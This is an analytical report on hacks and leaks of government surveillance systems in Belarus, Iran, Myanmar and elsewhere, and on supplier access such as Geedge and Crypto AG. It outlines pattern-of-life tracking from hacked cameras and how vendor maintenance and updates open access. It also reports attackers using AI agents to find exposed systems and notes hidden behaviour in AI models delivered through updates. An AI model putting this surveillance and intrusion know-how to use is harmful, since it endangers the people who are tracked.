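Some operations aimed to disable systems. The Belarusian Cyber Partisans said they had sabotaged more than 240 surveillance cameras. In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered in Belarus to invade Ukraine, the group encrypted files on the state railway's computers. It offered the key in exchange for the troops' departure and the release of political prisoners, but got neither. Euromaidan Press' *Inside Belarus' Cyber Partisans who derailed Putin's "Kyiv in three days" war* (2025) credits the railway attacks with crippling Russian logistics for two critical weeks. Gallagher's *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (2022) gives a smaller estimate from a former railway employee who sympathises with the saboteurs. The employee said hacking and physical sabotage together disrupted Russian military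 transport for a week in March but did not stop it. Gallagher could not independently verify the disruption or the repairs, though the railway did open 50 extra ticket offices while it restored its systems.

### Naming the secret police

The group's next large target was the KGB, the Belarusian security service that still uses its Soviet name. In April 2024 the hackers announced that they had personnel files on more than 8,600 of its employees. As proof they published a list of the KGB website's administrators, its database and its server logs, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Claim to Have Infiltrated Belarus’ Main Security Service*. This is stronger evidence that they accessed the website than that they had the personnel files. The KGB did not comment, but its website had reportedly been down for two months, according to The Record's *Belarus secret service website still down after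 hackers claim to breach it*.

Reform.news' *Belarusian "Cyber Partisans" Expose Over 2,000 More KGB Agents* reports that in October 2025 a Telegram chatbot run by the Cyber Partisans offered information on over 4,400 current and former KGB officers, searchable by name or photograph. Charter 97's *"Cyber Partisans" Declassified Nearly 6,500 Names Of KGB Officers And Agents* reports that the hackers also said they had the names of about 2,000 people who had been in contact with the KGB, but withheld the list because they expected more from the same source. A group that hacks to expose information can therefore withhold some of it to protect its access, as a foreign intelligence service would.

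Meanwhile BYPOL had used 10 million passport and driving-licence pictures from one of the stolen databases to build a face-recognition system, which it searched for suspected spies and for police officers seen attacking protesters on video. The former police lieutenant colonel Aliaksandr Azarau told Gallagher that the group could tell whether a person in a photograph was a spy or "just a student".

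A search that large is prone to false positives. If the software confuses two different people once in every million comparisons, a search through 10 million photographs will turn up about ten strangers, plus the right person if they are in the files. The exiles' knowledge of the police would help them narrow the list, but a student mistaken for a riot policeman would have no court to appeal to. A face-recognition chatbot that the Cyber Partisans released in 2023 treated a similarity score of 99% as reliable. That score is the software's measure of how alike two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same person.

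BYPOL also said in 2022 that its software could identify riot police in masks. It gave no details, and others soon debunked the claim, according to *For He Will Kill You with His Horrible Sight*, an essay on the unmasking of Belarusian police. The 2023 chatbot stopped working within months, without explanation.

### Intrusion, insiders and neglect

| Case | Apparent way in | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
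| Shanghai police database | Negligence, which criminals exploited | Journalists checked samples; total unproven |
| Zhangjiakou dashboard | Negligence | Finder recognised his own and colleagues' records |
| Xinjiang Police Files | Intrusion, according to Zenz | Reporters matched records to missing people |
| Evin prison footage | Intrusion, by the publishers' account | Iran's prison chief accepted responsibility |
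| Tehran cameras | Claimed intrusion | Number of cameras unproven |
| Geedge and MESA files | Unknown | Engineers' names match; long analysis by several organisations |
| Belarusian ministry databases | Intrusion with help from insiders, eased by negligence | Direct test by DW; other journalists' checks |

Intrusion accounts for the most cases, but negligence probably affected the most people, because the Shanghai database may have held more records than all the others combined. Insiders seldom acted alone in these cases, but in Belarus they guided the hackers and explained what the stolen files meant. The categories also overlap, since negligence, such as using a shared password that is easy to guess, makes intrusion easier.

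This record is a sample of successful hacks and leaks that somebody chose to announce. The Cyber Partisans' spokesperson, Yuliana Shemetovets, told Euromaidan Press that the group cannot disclose its most significant hacks because it wants to keep its access. She told The Record, in *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war*, that the group sometimes waits a year before announcing an attack. Intelligence services usually don't announce their hacks, and the owners of breached systems also have reasons to stay silent.

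Breaches that stay secret make enforcement systems look safer than they are, but failed attempts also rarely become public, which makes the systems look less safe. Seven successful breaches would mean the systems were nearly defenceless if there had been ten attempts, but rather well protected if there had been ten thousand, and outsiders don't know the number of attempts. The record is therefore better evidence of what attackers can do with stolen data than of how often they get in.

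### What the leaks changed

In 2021, exiles still hoped that the Belarusian files would lead to sanctions and trials. Azarau called them vital for documenting police abuses, and the Cyber Partisans keep data for use in a future court. DW reports that the hackers had also expected high-ranking officials to lose their jobs over the breach, but this didn't happen. The files did help the research group Bellingcat, which used stolen border-crossing records to expose Olga Kolobova, a Russian spy who had posed as a Latin American jewellery maker, according to The Record's *How Belarusian hacktivists are using digital tools to fight back*.

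The records also contradicted official statistics. Using the passport system's data on deaths, journalists at the television channel Current Time calculated that about 32,000 more Belarusians than expected had died in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. The government had reported 2,247 deaths from the disease. Excess deaths include deaths from other causes, but it is hard to explain a fourteenfold gap that way.

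Police officers became afraid after activists published their names and addresses. According to the essay on unmasking, landlords ended some officers' leases, relatives had trouble finding work, and many officers moved to other cities. Some left the force and burned their uniforms. One of the strongest reactions was to a September 2020 video that supposedly showed AI software recognising police through their balaclavas. Its maker later confessed that it was fake, so police, like citizens, can evidently fear surveillance that doesn't work.

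The officers who stayed did more to hide their identities. They testified in court under false names and by video link, sometimes wearing balaclavas and using software to disguise their voices, and state newspapers blurred their faces. Exposure therefore made serving the regime riskier, but it also led the regime to make its agents harder to identify. The Cyber Partisans said in 2021 that their disclosures would reduce police violence. Nobody has measured whether they did, and Lukashenko remained in power.

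The leaked Geedge source code may lead to better *circumvention tools*, which carry internet traffic past censorship, because it should help their designers learn how the firewall recognises them. When Wu wrote in September 2025, nobody had yet analysed the code carefully. Geedge can also change its methods once it knows what outsiders have.

Much of the harm falls on ordinary citizens. The Cyber Partisans promised to leave their data alone and reportedly kept it encrypted on a server with no internet connection, but CEPA points out that the hackers' professed ethics were the only safeguard. In a test by DW, the group handed over a private person's record without the checks it had promised, and called this a mistake. It also published the names and addresses of people who had reported their neighbours for supporting the protests. In 2023 it leaked 40,000 messages that people had sent to the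 KGB through its website over nine years. Some of the senders were informers, but others may only have had business with a state office.

Farrell and Schneier's argument about common knowledge may explain why such leaks don't necessarily lead to protests. Most of what the Cyber Partisans published concerned the regime's agents, and a list of informers may make readers distrust the neighbours they would have to march with. The stolen emergency calls also included voters' complaints about election fraud, which are better evidence of shared discontent.

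The authorities also tightened security. Large state enterprises reportedly told employees to use only older mobile phones without internet access. Returning to paper would make records harder to steal in bulk, but the ministry would lose the speed it had gained by computerising them. Courts declared the hackers' channels extremist and later designated the group as terrorist. Security agents searched the home of Azarau's 68-year-old mother, and police visited people who telephoned her. Shemetovets told The Record that attacks can set off purges as officials look for insiders. She welcomes this because it creates instability, but a purge may also remove people who would have leaked information or refused orders.

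The authorities nevertheless went on using software to recognise faces and number plates in video of the 2020 protests, according to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Human rights organisations also reported that the authorities had built fake copies of opposition chatbots to collect the details of people they could then arrest.

### AI agents as an aid to attackers

The Cyber Partisans needed experience from technical careers, help from insiders and months of work. AI agents might let less capable groups carry out similar hacks. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software, originally built for testing defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial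 ones. The agents searched faster and more thoroughly than people working without them, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run.

The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. This is consistent with attacks requiring less skill and labour while the best attackers can do no more than before. The situation is changing quickly. At the start of that month, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). By December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described a step change in that capability.

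Neglected databases are the obvious targets. The Shanghai database was open for more than a year, and the NCSC warned that a software agent can find in minutes an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Criminals and foreign spies can run the same software as dissidents, and they may reach the data first.

Current agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. Being detected may not matter to a criminal abroad, but a dissident inside the country could go to prison, and a spy could lose access that took years to build. Agents also can't replace an affiliate who walks into a government building or a former officer who recognises a commander's voice.

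AI may help more once the data is out. One person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 18 years to listen to two million minutes of telephone calls, whereas software can transcribe and search them quickly. SecurityWeek reports that AI can also search video in real time, a task that once took teams of analysts weeks or months. Governments can therefore no longer rely on the volume of their recordings to hide the contents.

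Defenders can use AI agents to look for their own weaknesses, and the NCSC said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But someone in each police office has to do that work, and the Shanghai police were running five-year-old software that could be accessed without a password.

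## Foreign intelligence services inside surveillance networks

Unlike the Belarusian hackers, intelligence services don't want publicity, so outsiders learn about their work only when someone involved decides to talk. Several people did after Israel killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, in Tehran on 28 February 2026. They said, almost all of them anonymously, that Israel had spent years watching Tehran through the Iranian government's own street cameras.

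### The network and the ways into it

Iran has installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by SecurityWeek. The authorities use face recognition in the metro to identify women who aren't wearing the compulsory headscarf. Forbidden Stories' *Eyes of Iran*, which draws on leaked company files, reports that Iran secretly acquired Russian software to do this. Western sanctions make the network harder to protect, because Iran often has to rely on Chinese-made electronics, older equipment and pirated copies of Windows.

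No public account explains how Israel got into the Iranian cameras. In Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, the security researcher Matt Brown suspects that they were on a private network unreachable from the open internet. Such a network is hard to enter, but an intruder who gets in often finds cameras without passwords, because the designers assumed that no enemy would get that far. A single disloyal insider can also let an intruder in.

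The cameras were one of thousands of targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) relies on anonymous senior Israeli officials, who trace the campaign to an exchange of cyberattacks about five years earlier. Israel closed Iranian petrol stations and stopped members of the Basij, a militia the regime uses as a security force, from withdrawing cash. Meanwhile, the officials said, the Israeli military's electronic spying branch, Unit 8200, was breaking into phone calls, traffic cameras and security databases. Some of the databases covered the buildings where Iran's leaders would take refuge during an attack or uprising.

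The officials said that Israel had also penetrated the central hubs through which Iran had begun routing its internet traffic. Iran built the hubs so that it could cut citizens off from the internet, but they gathered the messages of officials, bodyguards and their relatives in one place as well.

### A council meeting under a mountain

On 16 June 2025, the fourth day of a twelve-day war with Israel, Iran's Supreme National Security Council met in a bunker 100 feet below a mountain slope in western Tehran. The members arrived in separate cars and left their phones behind. Israeli jets dropped six bombs on the entrances, killing guards outside. Everyone in the bunker survived, including President Masoud Pezeshkian, who hurt a leg.

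On 30 September, Mahmoud Nabavian, a member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, publicly said that Israel had found the meeting through the city's surveillance network, according to Iran International's *Israel can monitor every single move in Iran using traffic cameras* (2025). He warned that every camera at Tehran's intersections was "in the hands of Israel". Iran International's *Tehran city official confirms traffic-camera images were used by Israel* (2025) reports that a city councillor, Mehdi Abbasi, implicitly confirmed in November that traffic-camera images had gone abroad. Moser's *Iranian general claims Israel, US spy via Tehran surveillance cameras* reports a claim by the Iranian general Jalali that a 2022 cyberattack on a steel plant also began in the plant's camera network.

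A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Deccan Herald as *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*, gives a different explanation. It draws on interviews with nine people from Israel's military and intelligence services and seven from the Iranian side, including two in the Revolutionary Guard. By this account, Israel tracked the phones of bodyguards who waited outside the bunker. Iran had banned guards from carrying phones only days earlier, but somebody broke the rule. Khamenei had ordered large contingents of bodyguards because he feared assassination, and an Israeli defence official called their number a weakness that Israel had exploited.

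Both explanations could be true, since cameras can follow a car while a phone confirms where its passengers went. The phone explanation is better supported because it comes from officials on both sides. Nabavian spoke under his own name, which makes him accountable for his claim, but he did not explain how he knew. Iranian officials also disagreed about the larger cause. The Revolutionary Guard general Ahmad Vahidi said that Israel got most of its intelligence through technology, while a former vice president, Mostafa Hashemi Taba, said that infiltration had reached the highest levels of decision-making. Vahidi had an obvious reason to prefer the technical explanation, because his service guards the leadership.

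### New cameras, then a killing

Despite Nabavian's warning, Iran installed new cameras to monitor crowds when protests broke out in December 2025, according to The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount*, which reprints a Financial Times investigation. A regional official told the Financial Times that Israel hacked the new video streams in real time and used them to identify members of the Basij militia. When the Basij set up wartime checkpoints in March 2026, many members stopped wearing their distinctive camouflage jackets. Israel could reportedly still identify them by combining footage from traffic and dashboard cameras with car registrations and drone observations of movement there.

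If this is accurate, Israel could watch the regime's enforcers through the cameras the regime had installed to watch its opponents. The Belarusian exiles had tried something similar with stolen passport photographs, but they used old records, whereas Israel was reportedly watching live. Nobody has published how many Basij members Israel identified, how often it was wrong, or whether the militia changed its behaviour as a result.

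Khamenei's death involved more kinds of intelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Israel had monitored his almost weekly meetings with his closest advisers for much of the previous year. Planners had raised the possibility of bombing one of these meetings before the June war, but Israel and the United States prioritised Iran's nuclear programme.

The cameras mainly helped Israel study the people around Khamenei. *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), an earlier Financial Times investigation reprinted in The Irish Times, reports that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years before and was sending their encrypted images to servers in Israel. One camera showed where bodyguards and drivers parked their own cars near Pasteur Street, where Khamenei had his offices. Software then added each guard's address, working hours, route to work and usual passenger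 to a record that intelligence officers call a "pattern of life".

The United States and Israel had planned to begin the war at night, but then they learned that Khamenei and his senior officials would meet on Saturday morning. The CIA had followed him for months and gave Israel "high fidelity" intelligence about his position, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising the New York Times. The hacked cameras and phone networks showed officials heading for the meeting, but the Americans had "more concrete" information from a human source. Israel also interfered with about a dozen mobile phone masts nearby, so that anyone calling to warn the guards would find the line busy.

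Secure cameras might not have saved Khamenei. The human source might have been enough to set the time of the attack, though Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers to confirm independently that a target is present, and live pictures would help with that. His own choices also mattered. He was above ground on a morning when an American fleet was waiting nearby, although he had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not reach. In July 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, admitted that the breach behind the killing "likely still exists". Israel National News' *Iran FM admits suspected Israeli intelligence leak inside regime likely still exists* (2026) connects his admission with fears of an informer inside the regime.

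### How well supported each claim is

| Claim | Who makes it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Israel found the June 2025 council meeting through cameras | Nabavian; also an Israeli documentary, according to SecurityWeek | Named official who gives no basis; other officials credit phones |
| Israel had access to Tehran's traffic cameras | Abbasi, by implication; anonymous sources in several outlets | Best supported, because it comes from both sides |
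| The access covered nearly all the cameras and lasted years | Two people in The Irish Times, one in SecurityWeek | Anonymous, and possibly the same people |
| A human source confirmed Khamenei's meeting | Two people in The Irish Times; the CIA declined to comment | Anonymous |
| Israel watched new protest cameras live and identified Basij members | One regional official in The Irish Times | A single anonymous official |

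Several outlets reporting the same thing may not be independent evidence. An Israeli official confirmed the camera hack to CNN, whose report ABC15 carried, and two people described it to the Associated Press, but none of the outlets can say whether their sources also talked to the others. Anonymous officials also contradict each other on details. According to the Deccan Herald, Israel killed the Revolutionary Guard commander Amir Ali Hajizadeh in a bunker on the first day of the June war, but the Philadelphia Inquirer's source said Israel adjusted the strike as he moved from an office to a nearby apartment.

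Sources may have reasons to overstate the cameras' role. Israel gains if Iranian officials believe it sees everything, and crediting the cameras draws attention away from a spy who may still be in place. But revealing a method normally makes it less useful, so a service that wanted to keep using the cameras would have good reason to say nothing about them.

### What searchable video changed

Intruders could break into cameras long before they could make much use of them. A thousand cameras record 24,000 hours of video a day, and watching all of it at normal speed would take 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Older software could run a few dozen preset searches, such as for a number plate or a make of car. From about 2023, new tools let an analyst type a description instead. The Irish Times lists examples including two men handing a bag to each other, a recently repainted vehicle, and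 a person who has changed clothes several times in a day.

Tools like these generally rely on a model trained on many images paired with written descriptions. The model turns each clip and each typed phrase into a list of numbers, so that clips and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. A computer can process the stored footage once and keep the results. Each search then compares the phrase with every clip and returns the closest matches, including events that nobody thought important at the time.

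An analyst might read the number plates of cars that park near a guarded gate at the same hour each morning, then look for those plates on other cameras until they lead to a home street. A single match is only a lead, but matches collected over weeks form a record of someone's daily life.

The software doesn't need to be very accurate for this, because routines repeat. Suppose it recognises a guard's car on 60% of the days when the car is there, and wrongly reports it on 5% of the days when it isn't. If the car parks there every day for 20 working days, the software has about an 87% chance of reporting it on at least ten of them. If the car is never there, the chance is about 1 in 90 million. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which would be false if a similar car parked in the same place every day. Even so, software that would be dangerous as the sole basis for an arrest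 can work well for studying habits.

ABC15 reports that Israel used an AI-powered "target production machine" to combine images, intercepted communications, satellite pictures and informers' reports and produce map coordinates, but that people had to validate its recommendations. Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence officer who now directs Iran research at an institute in Tel Aviv, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI let Israel use data that had always been available but that nobody could process.

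A camera network can be worth more to an enemy than to its owner if the enemy has better software for analysing the footage. Iranian hackers got into Israeli cameras but couldn't process the continuous stream of images, according to The Irish Times. Analysis software is becoming easier to get. One supplier to Israeli intelligence is a Tel Aviv start-up with 15 employees.

The owner's analysis tools could also help an intruder. Procurement records show that China is buying cameras and software that can interpret scenes and retrieve footage in response to written prompts. An intruder who reached such a system might be able to search for the relevant minute of video instead of copying thousands of hours abroad. Many newer cameras also do part of the analysis themselves. According to Scientific American, some transmit a digital representation of each face along with the picture, so an intruder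 in a network built to identify dissidents could obtain those representations too.

### Moscow seals a network and Beijing buys more

Russia's security services reacted to Khamenei's death by shutting down parts of the camera system that protects President Vladimir Putin and his closest aides, two people told the Financial Times. One of them said the services turned the system back on only after engineers had searched it thoroughly and tried to isolate it from the internet. Putin's spokesman did not respond to questions. The system is separate from the nearly 300,000 cameras that watch Moscow's residents, and neither source described a similar shutdown of those cameras.

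On 26 May 2026 the head of Russia's FSB security service, Alexander Bortnikov, told security chiefs from former Soviet countries that the killings in Tehran were "a clear warning sign" and that software backdoors in the city's video systems had helped to locate the victims. He also said that relying on Western technology was dangerous, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Warns Smart Cameras Could Expose Leaders’ Locations*. Bortnikov is a named official, but he represents a third country and offered no public evidence that anyone had planted a backdoor rather than exploited an ordinary flaw. His warning about Western technology fits the pirated copies of Windows, but it does not fit Tehran very well overall, because much of the equipment was Chinese and the metro's face-recognition software was Russian.

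Sealing the Kremlin's own system may protect Putin but not the people around him. A Ukrainian hacker told the Financial Times that cameras in Moscow, some near the Kremlin, "are still working and regularly hacked". Ukraine's intelligence services have penetrated Russian traffic cameras and used phone location data to help kill senior officers in Moscow. The Tehran cameras were reportedly damaging because they showed where bodyguards parked, which an ordinary street camera can do.

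Chinese officials have said less about cameras. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) describes an April 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, in which the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, pointed to the use of AI in the Iran war to combine intelligence and recognise targets. He concluded that China should move from reacting to threats towards early warning and "proactive shaping". That suggests more monitoring, as do the procurement records. An official from one of the "Five Eyes", an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, told the Financial Times that the Chinese put up the cameras and "all we have to do is find a way in".

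### The capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, eight weeks before Khamenei's death, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in September that the raid depended on a "flawless intelligence picture" built on cyber operations, and that troops found and seized Maduro within four minutes of landing. Defense One's *CIA cyber intelligence helped US forces capture Maduro, deputy director says* (2026) notes that he did not identify the systems involved or explain how they revealed Maduro's location. Ellis was explaining why the CIA had just raised the status of its cyber unit, so he had a reason to praise its work.

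Cyber operations may also have cut the power in Caracas. President Donald Trump said that the lights went out because of "a certain expertise" that the United States had. In RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, Louise Marie Hurel explains why outsiders can't tell whether a cyberattack was responsible. Venezuela's grid had been failing for years. Maduro blamed an American cyberattack for a huge blackout in 2019, while most experts blamed decay and a fire that destroyed transmission lines. In 2026, American forces could also have used jamming aircraft and graphite bombs, which short-circuit power lines. Hurel adds that by disabling systems in a large cyberattack, the United States might have lost access that it would want afterwards for monitoring the country.

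None of these accounts shows that the CIA used Venezuela's surveillance cameras or any other part of an enforcement system. The raid is good evidence that the United States values digital spying on a hostile leader, but it provides little evidence about whether Maduro's own enforcement system made him easier to find.

### Misses, and hacked cameras in democracies

The same kind of technology failed for a year to find Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader who planned the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Israel and its allies devoted vast resources to the search in Gaza, including software meant to pick out his long stride in a crowd. Israeli troops killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter. A drone filmed his last moments but did not identify him, because he was wearing goggles and a scarf that hid his distinctive ears.

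Pattern-of-life analysis relies on routine, and running a government gave Khamenei more of one than Sinwar had as a fugitive. Khamenei had an office, a staff and a nearly weekly meeting. Leaders can still break their routines. In March 2026 Israel bombed the building in Qom where it expected the clerics choosing Khamenei's successor to gather, but they had met online. An Israeli official said afterwards that the aim had been to prevent the meeting.

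Democracies use the same vulnerable cameras. Hamas hacked some in southern Israel to watch army patrols before its 2023 attack, according to Israeli media cited by SecurityWeek. Russia hacked cameras in Kyiv in 2024 and at border crossings in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Israeli Officials Warn Iran Is Hijacking Security Cameras to Spy* (2025) reports that Iran tapped private cameras in Israel during the June 2025 war to see where its missiles had landed. Israel's cyber chief, Yossi Karadi, later said that Iran had also used parking and road cameras to follow prominent Israelis, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*.

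Israel's National Cyber Directorate confirmed that hackers broke into more than 250 cameras in the country between April 2025 and April 2026. One overlooked a chicken farm near the Lebanese border and showed Israeli forces. The farmer noticed that the camera's app had switched to Arabic. Iranian hackers had also gained access to a street camera facing the Weizmann Institute before a missile hit the institute in June 2025, but NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026) reports no proof that the footage guided the missile.

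These cases make a purely political explanation hard to defend. Less (2026) writes in *One Eye on Zion, the Other on Beijing* that the weakness is "not unique to Iran" and cites a 2021 count of almost 66,000 cameras in Israel made by two Chinese companies. When the engineer Paul Marrapese scanned the internet for unprotected feeds in 2026, he found nearly three million, fewer than 2,000 of them in Iran. His scan could not reach closed government networks, but it shows that careless camera owners are common outside Iran too.

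### What is peculiar to autocracies

Iran's losses may owe more to its enemy than to its form of government. Iran is poorer and under sanctions, and its enemy has one of the world's best electronic spying services. Russia and Ukraine have very different political systems, and each has broken into the other's cameras. Democracies also have disloyal insiders. Israel arrested dozens of its own citizens in a single year on charges of spying for Iran.

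A clearer difference is how easily a government can give up a camera's view. The Israeli directorate helped the farmer secure his camera and turn it away from the troops, and nobody's hold on power depended on where it pointed. A regime that fears crowds needs cameras where crowds gather, which in a capital may be near its leaders' offices. Iran's decision to install more cameras within months of Nabavian's warning makes sense if its leaders considered protesters a more urgent threat than Israeli spies.

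Autocracies also have central systems that an elected government has less reason to build, such as hubs that can cut a whole country off from the internet and camera networks that cover every demonstration, recording plain-clothes militiamen as well as protesters. A democracy with a citywide police camera network runs much of the same risk, because cameras bought for traffic or burglary can still reveal a minister's car. The difference is one of degree, and it grows with how much of the population's life the state tries to watch.

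Israel's access did not noticeably protect the people the cameras were meant to control. In January 2026, Iranian security forces killed many thousands of demonstrators when Israel reportedly had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and was watching the new protest cameras live.

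## What sellers of exported surveillance systems can see and control

Israel reportedly had to break into Tehran's cameras. A company that sells a government its surveillance equipment may get similar access by contract, because many buyers can't install, repair and update the equipment themselves. Most of this access is ordinary commercial practice. Evidence that a seller's government has used it to spy on the buyer is much rarer, though one historical case is beyond dispute.

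### The ordinary channels

When a police server fails, an engineer in the seller's office may connect to it over the internet, read its logs and change its settings. This work often requires administrator rights, which may also let the engineer open stored records or create accounts.

The seller can influence a system through software updates without anybody logging in. The maker normally attaches a digital signature to each update, and the device won't install software without one. The signature proves that the update came from the maker unaltered, but not that it is harmless. An update may also install a new AI model, in which a hidden behaviour could be harder to find than in ordinary code.

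A cloud account lets a camera's owner watch its video from a phone. The camera keeps a connection open to the seller's servers, which send the video on to the phone. The seller may be able to watch the video too, unless the camera encrypts it with a key that only the owner holds.

Resident engineers work in the client's control rooms, where they can learn things that aren't on any network, such as which officers understand the system and who gives them orders. Sellers also keep copies of clients' data, because developers need real traffic to test their products. Once a copy has left the country, the client can't check who reads it or whether the seller deletes it.

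### Geedge's foreign clients

The leaked Geedge files document most of these channels. InterSecLab, a digital-security laboratory, analysed the files and found that Geedge had contracts with five foreign governments, one of which the laboratory could not identify. Kazakhstan was among the first clients, soon after Geedge was founded in 2018. Ethiopia followed around 2021, Myanmar in 2022 with a pilot installation, and Pakistan in 2023.

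Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, is installed in internet companies' networks. It uses *deep packet inspection*, which means examining the data passing through, to identify which site or app each person is using, and it can block access to it. According to The Diplomat (2025), Geedge's products can also locate people, give them reputation scores and put malware on their devices.

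The agreement with Myanmar's military government is the best documented. *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), by the covert activist group Justice For Myanmar, reports that Geedge technicians visited in 2022 to survey the network and its server rooms. They trained officials and showed them how to block VPNs, which hide a user's traffic from the local network. Geedge offered a three-year warranty with monthly updates and visits by technicians. After that, it expected the ministry to buy a support package that would station two Geedge engineers in the country.

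The equipment went into 26 data centres belonging to 13 internet companies and gateways. It sends data to two command centres run by the junta's own cybersecurity agency. Outsiders knew much less before the leak. *The Myanmar junta’s partners in digital surveillance and censorship*, by the same group, could not confirm whether the Chinese technicians reported to be installing the system worked for Geedge.

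InterSecLab found that the exported systems rely on Geedge employees in China to manage them remotely, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes*. Clients still make many daily decisions. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) describes an application in which local staff choose which VPNs to block or allow, while Geedge updates the underlying inspection software from China. In Pakistan, the telecommunications regulator runs the system and a local company helped install and maintain it, according to Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025).

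Anonymous Network Community, which translated InterSecLab's report for Taiwanese readers, goes further in its notice *The Internet Coup* (2025), suggesting that both the Chinese government and its clients can activate blocking rules with a single click. Remote management might make that possible, but Tong and Cai found no explicit state directives in the leak.

### Clients' data in a Chinese laboratory

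InterSecLab also found that Geedge shared data about its clients' internet users with students at MESA, the research group from which it had recruited many engineers. *Geedge Cases*, a separate analysis by Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, supports part of this. It extracted 6.9 million working domain names from the leak and tested whether censors blocked them in China, Algeria, Myanmar and Pakistan. The file with the most blocked names (57,362) was in MESA's code repositories, and its title contained "E21", Geedge's code for Ethiopia. The names seemed to come from taps on a live network, which had recorded the site names that browsers send when they open an encrypted connection.

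Such a list shows a country's browsing habits but not who visited which site, so it is weaker evidence of spying than a file of officials' messages. Sheffey and colleagues found few of the clients' own block lists, which they explain are sensitive customer data. Geedge apparently kept some information out of even its own shared files.

MESA is a state institution, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It worked on cybersecurity for the Communist Party's congress in 2012 and later won a state prize for secrecy technology, according to Wu. The files therefore show that foreign clients' data reached a Chinese state body, but not that an intelligence service requested or used it. China's Foreign Ministry, its internet regulator and Geedge did not answer questions for The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025).

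The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB (2025), warned that Chinese authorities can access data stored in China and have legal tools to make private companies help with espionage. It rated the threat from data transfers to China and remote administration from there as "High", meaning likely to very likely. However, its example of actual Chinese spying was a cyber campaign against the Czech foreign ministry, with no mention of a supplier misusing its maintenance access.

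If a seller did spy through such a gateway, the client might struggle to notice. Myanmar has about 33.4 million internet users. If each used one gigabyte a day and someone secretly copied the traffic of ten officials, the copies would add about one part in 3.3 million to the country's traffic. That increase would be too small to notice, so an inspector would have to find the instruction to copy.

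In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built and ran their own copy of the Geedge gateway. They identified quirks in how it generates random numbers and reads traffic, and used them to find similar systems in China's own Great Firewall. Chinese engineers who maintain the domestic firewall therefore probably know the weaknesses of the version sold to foreign clients. But a flaw that China left in shared code on purpose could also expose its own network, which gives it some reason not to plant one.

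### Crypto AG, the proven case

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company whose machines encrypted governments' messages. Crypto AG sold to more than 120 countries, and the agencies had it weaken many of the machines so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages. The BND left in the 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. Miller (2020) reported this in the Washington Post's *The intelligence coup of the century*, using the agencies' internal histories.

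Clients transmitted their encrypted messages by radio or cable, and the agencies intercepted them and used the planted weakness to decrypt them. The machines didn't need to send anything back to Switzerland. Disconnecting a device from its maker is therefore no protection if the maker's government can collect the output another way.

Most of Crypto AG's employees didn't know who owned it, and their honest work sometimes interfered with its owners' spying. In 1977 Syria's diplomatic messages suddenly became unreadable to the intelligence agencies intercepting them. An engineer, Peter Frutiger, had travelled to Damascus to deal with complaints and had apparently fixed the weaknesses without permission. The chief executive, who knew who owned the company, fired him.

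The operation also continued after buyers became suspicious. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing of the CIA's role. Several governments then cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they distrusted the company's Western ties.

The Crypto AG case shows that a seller can deceive well-resourced governments for decades. It is weaker evidence of how common such arrangements are, since the agencies owned the company outright and chose it because its customers trusted Swiss neutrality. By contrast, a government that buys a firewall from Geedge already knows which state backs the seller.

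### The African Union's headquarters

The best-known accusation against China is still unproven. China paid for the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012, and Chinese companies built and equipped it. In January 2018 Tilouine and Kadiri reported in Le Monde that technicians had noticed heavy network traffic between midnight and 2 a.m., when the offices were almost empty. The newspaper's anonymous sources said the building's servers had copied their contents to Shanghai every night for five years. A later search reportedly found microphones in desks and walls.

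China's ambassador to the African Union called the report ridiculous. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who chaired the organisation's commission, said the allegations were totally false. Huawei, which had supplied much of the building's computer equipment, denied any part in a leak.

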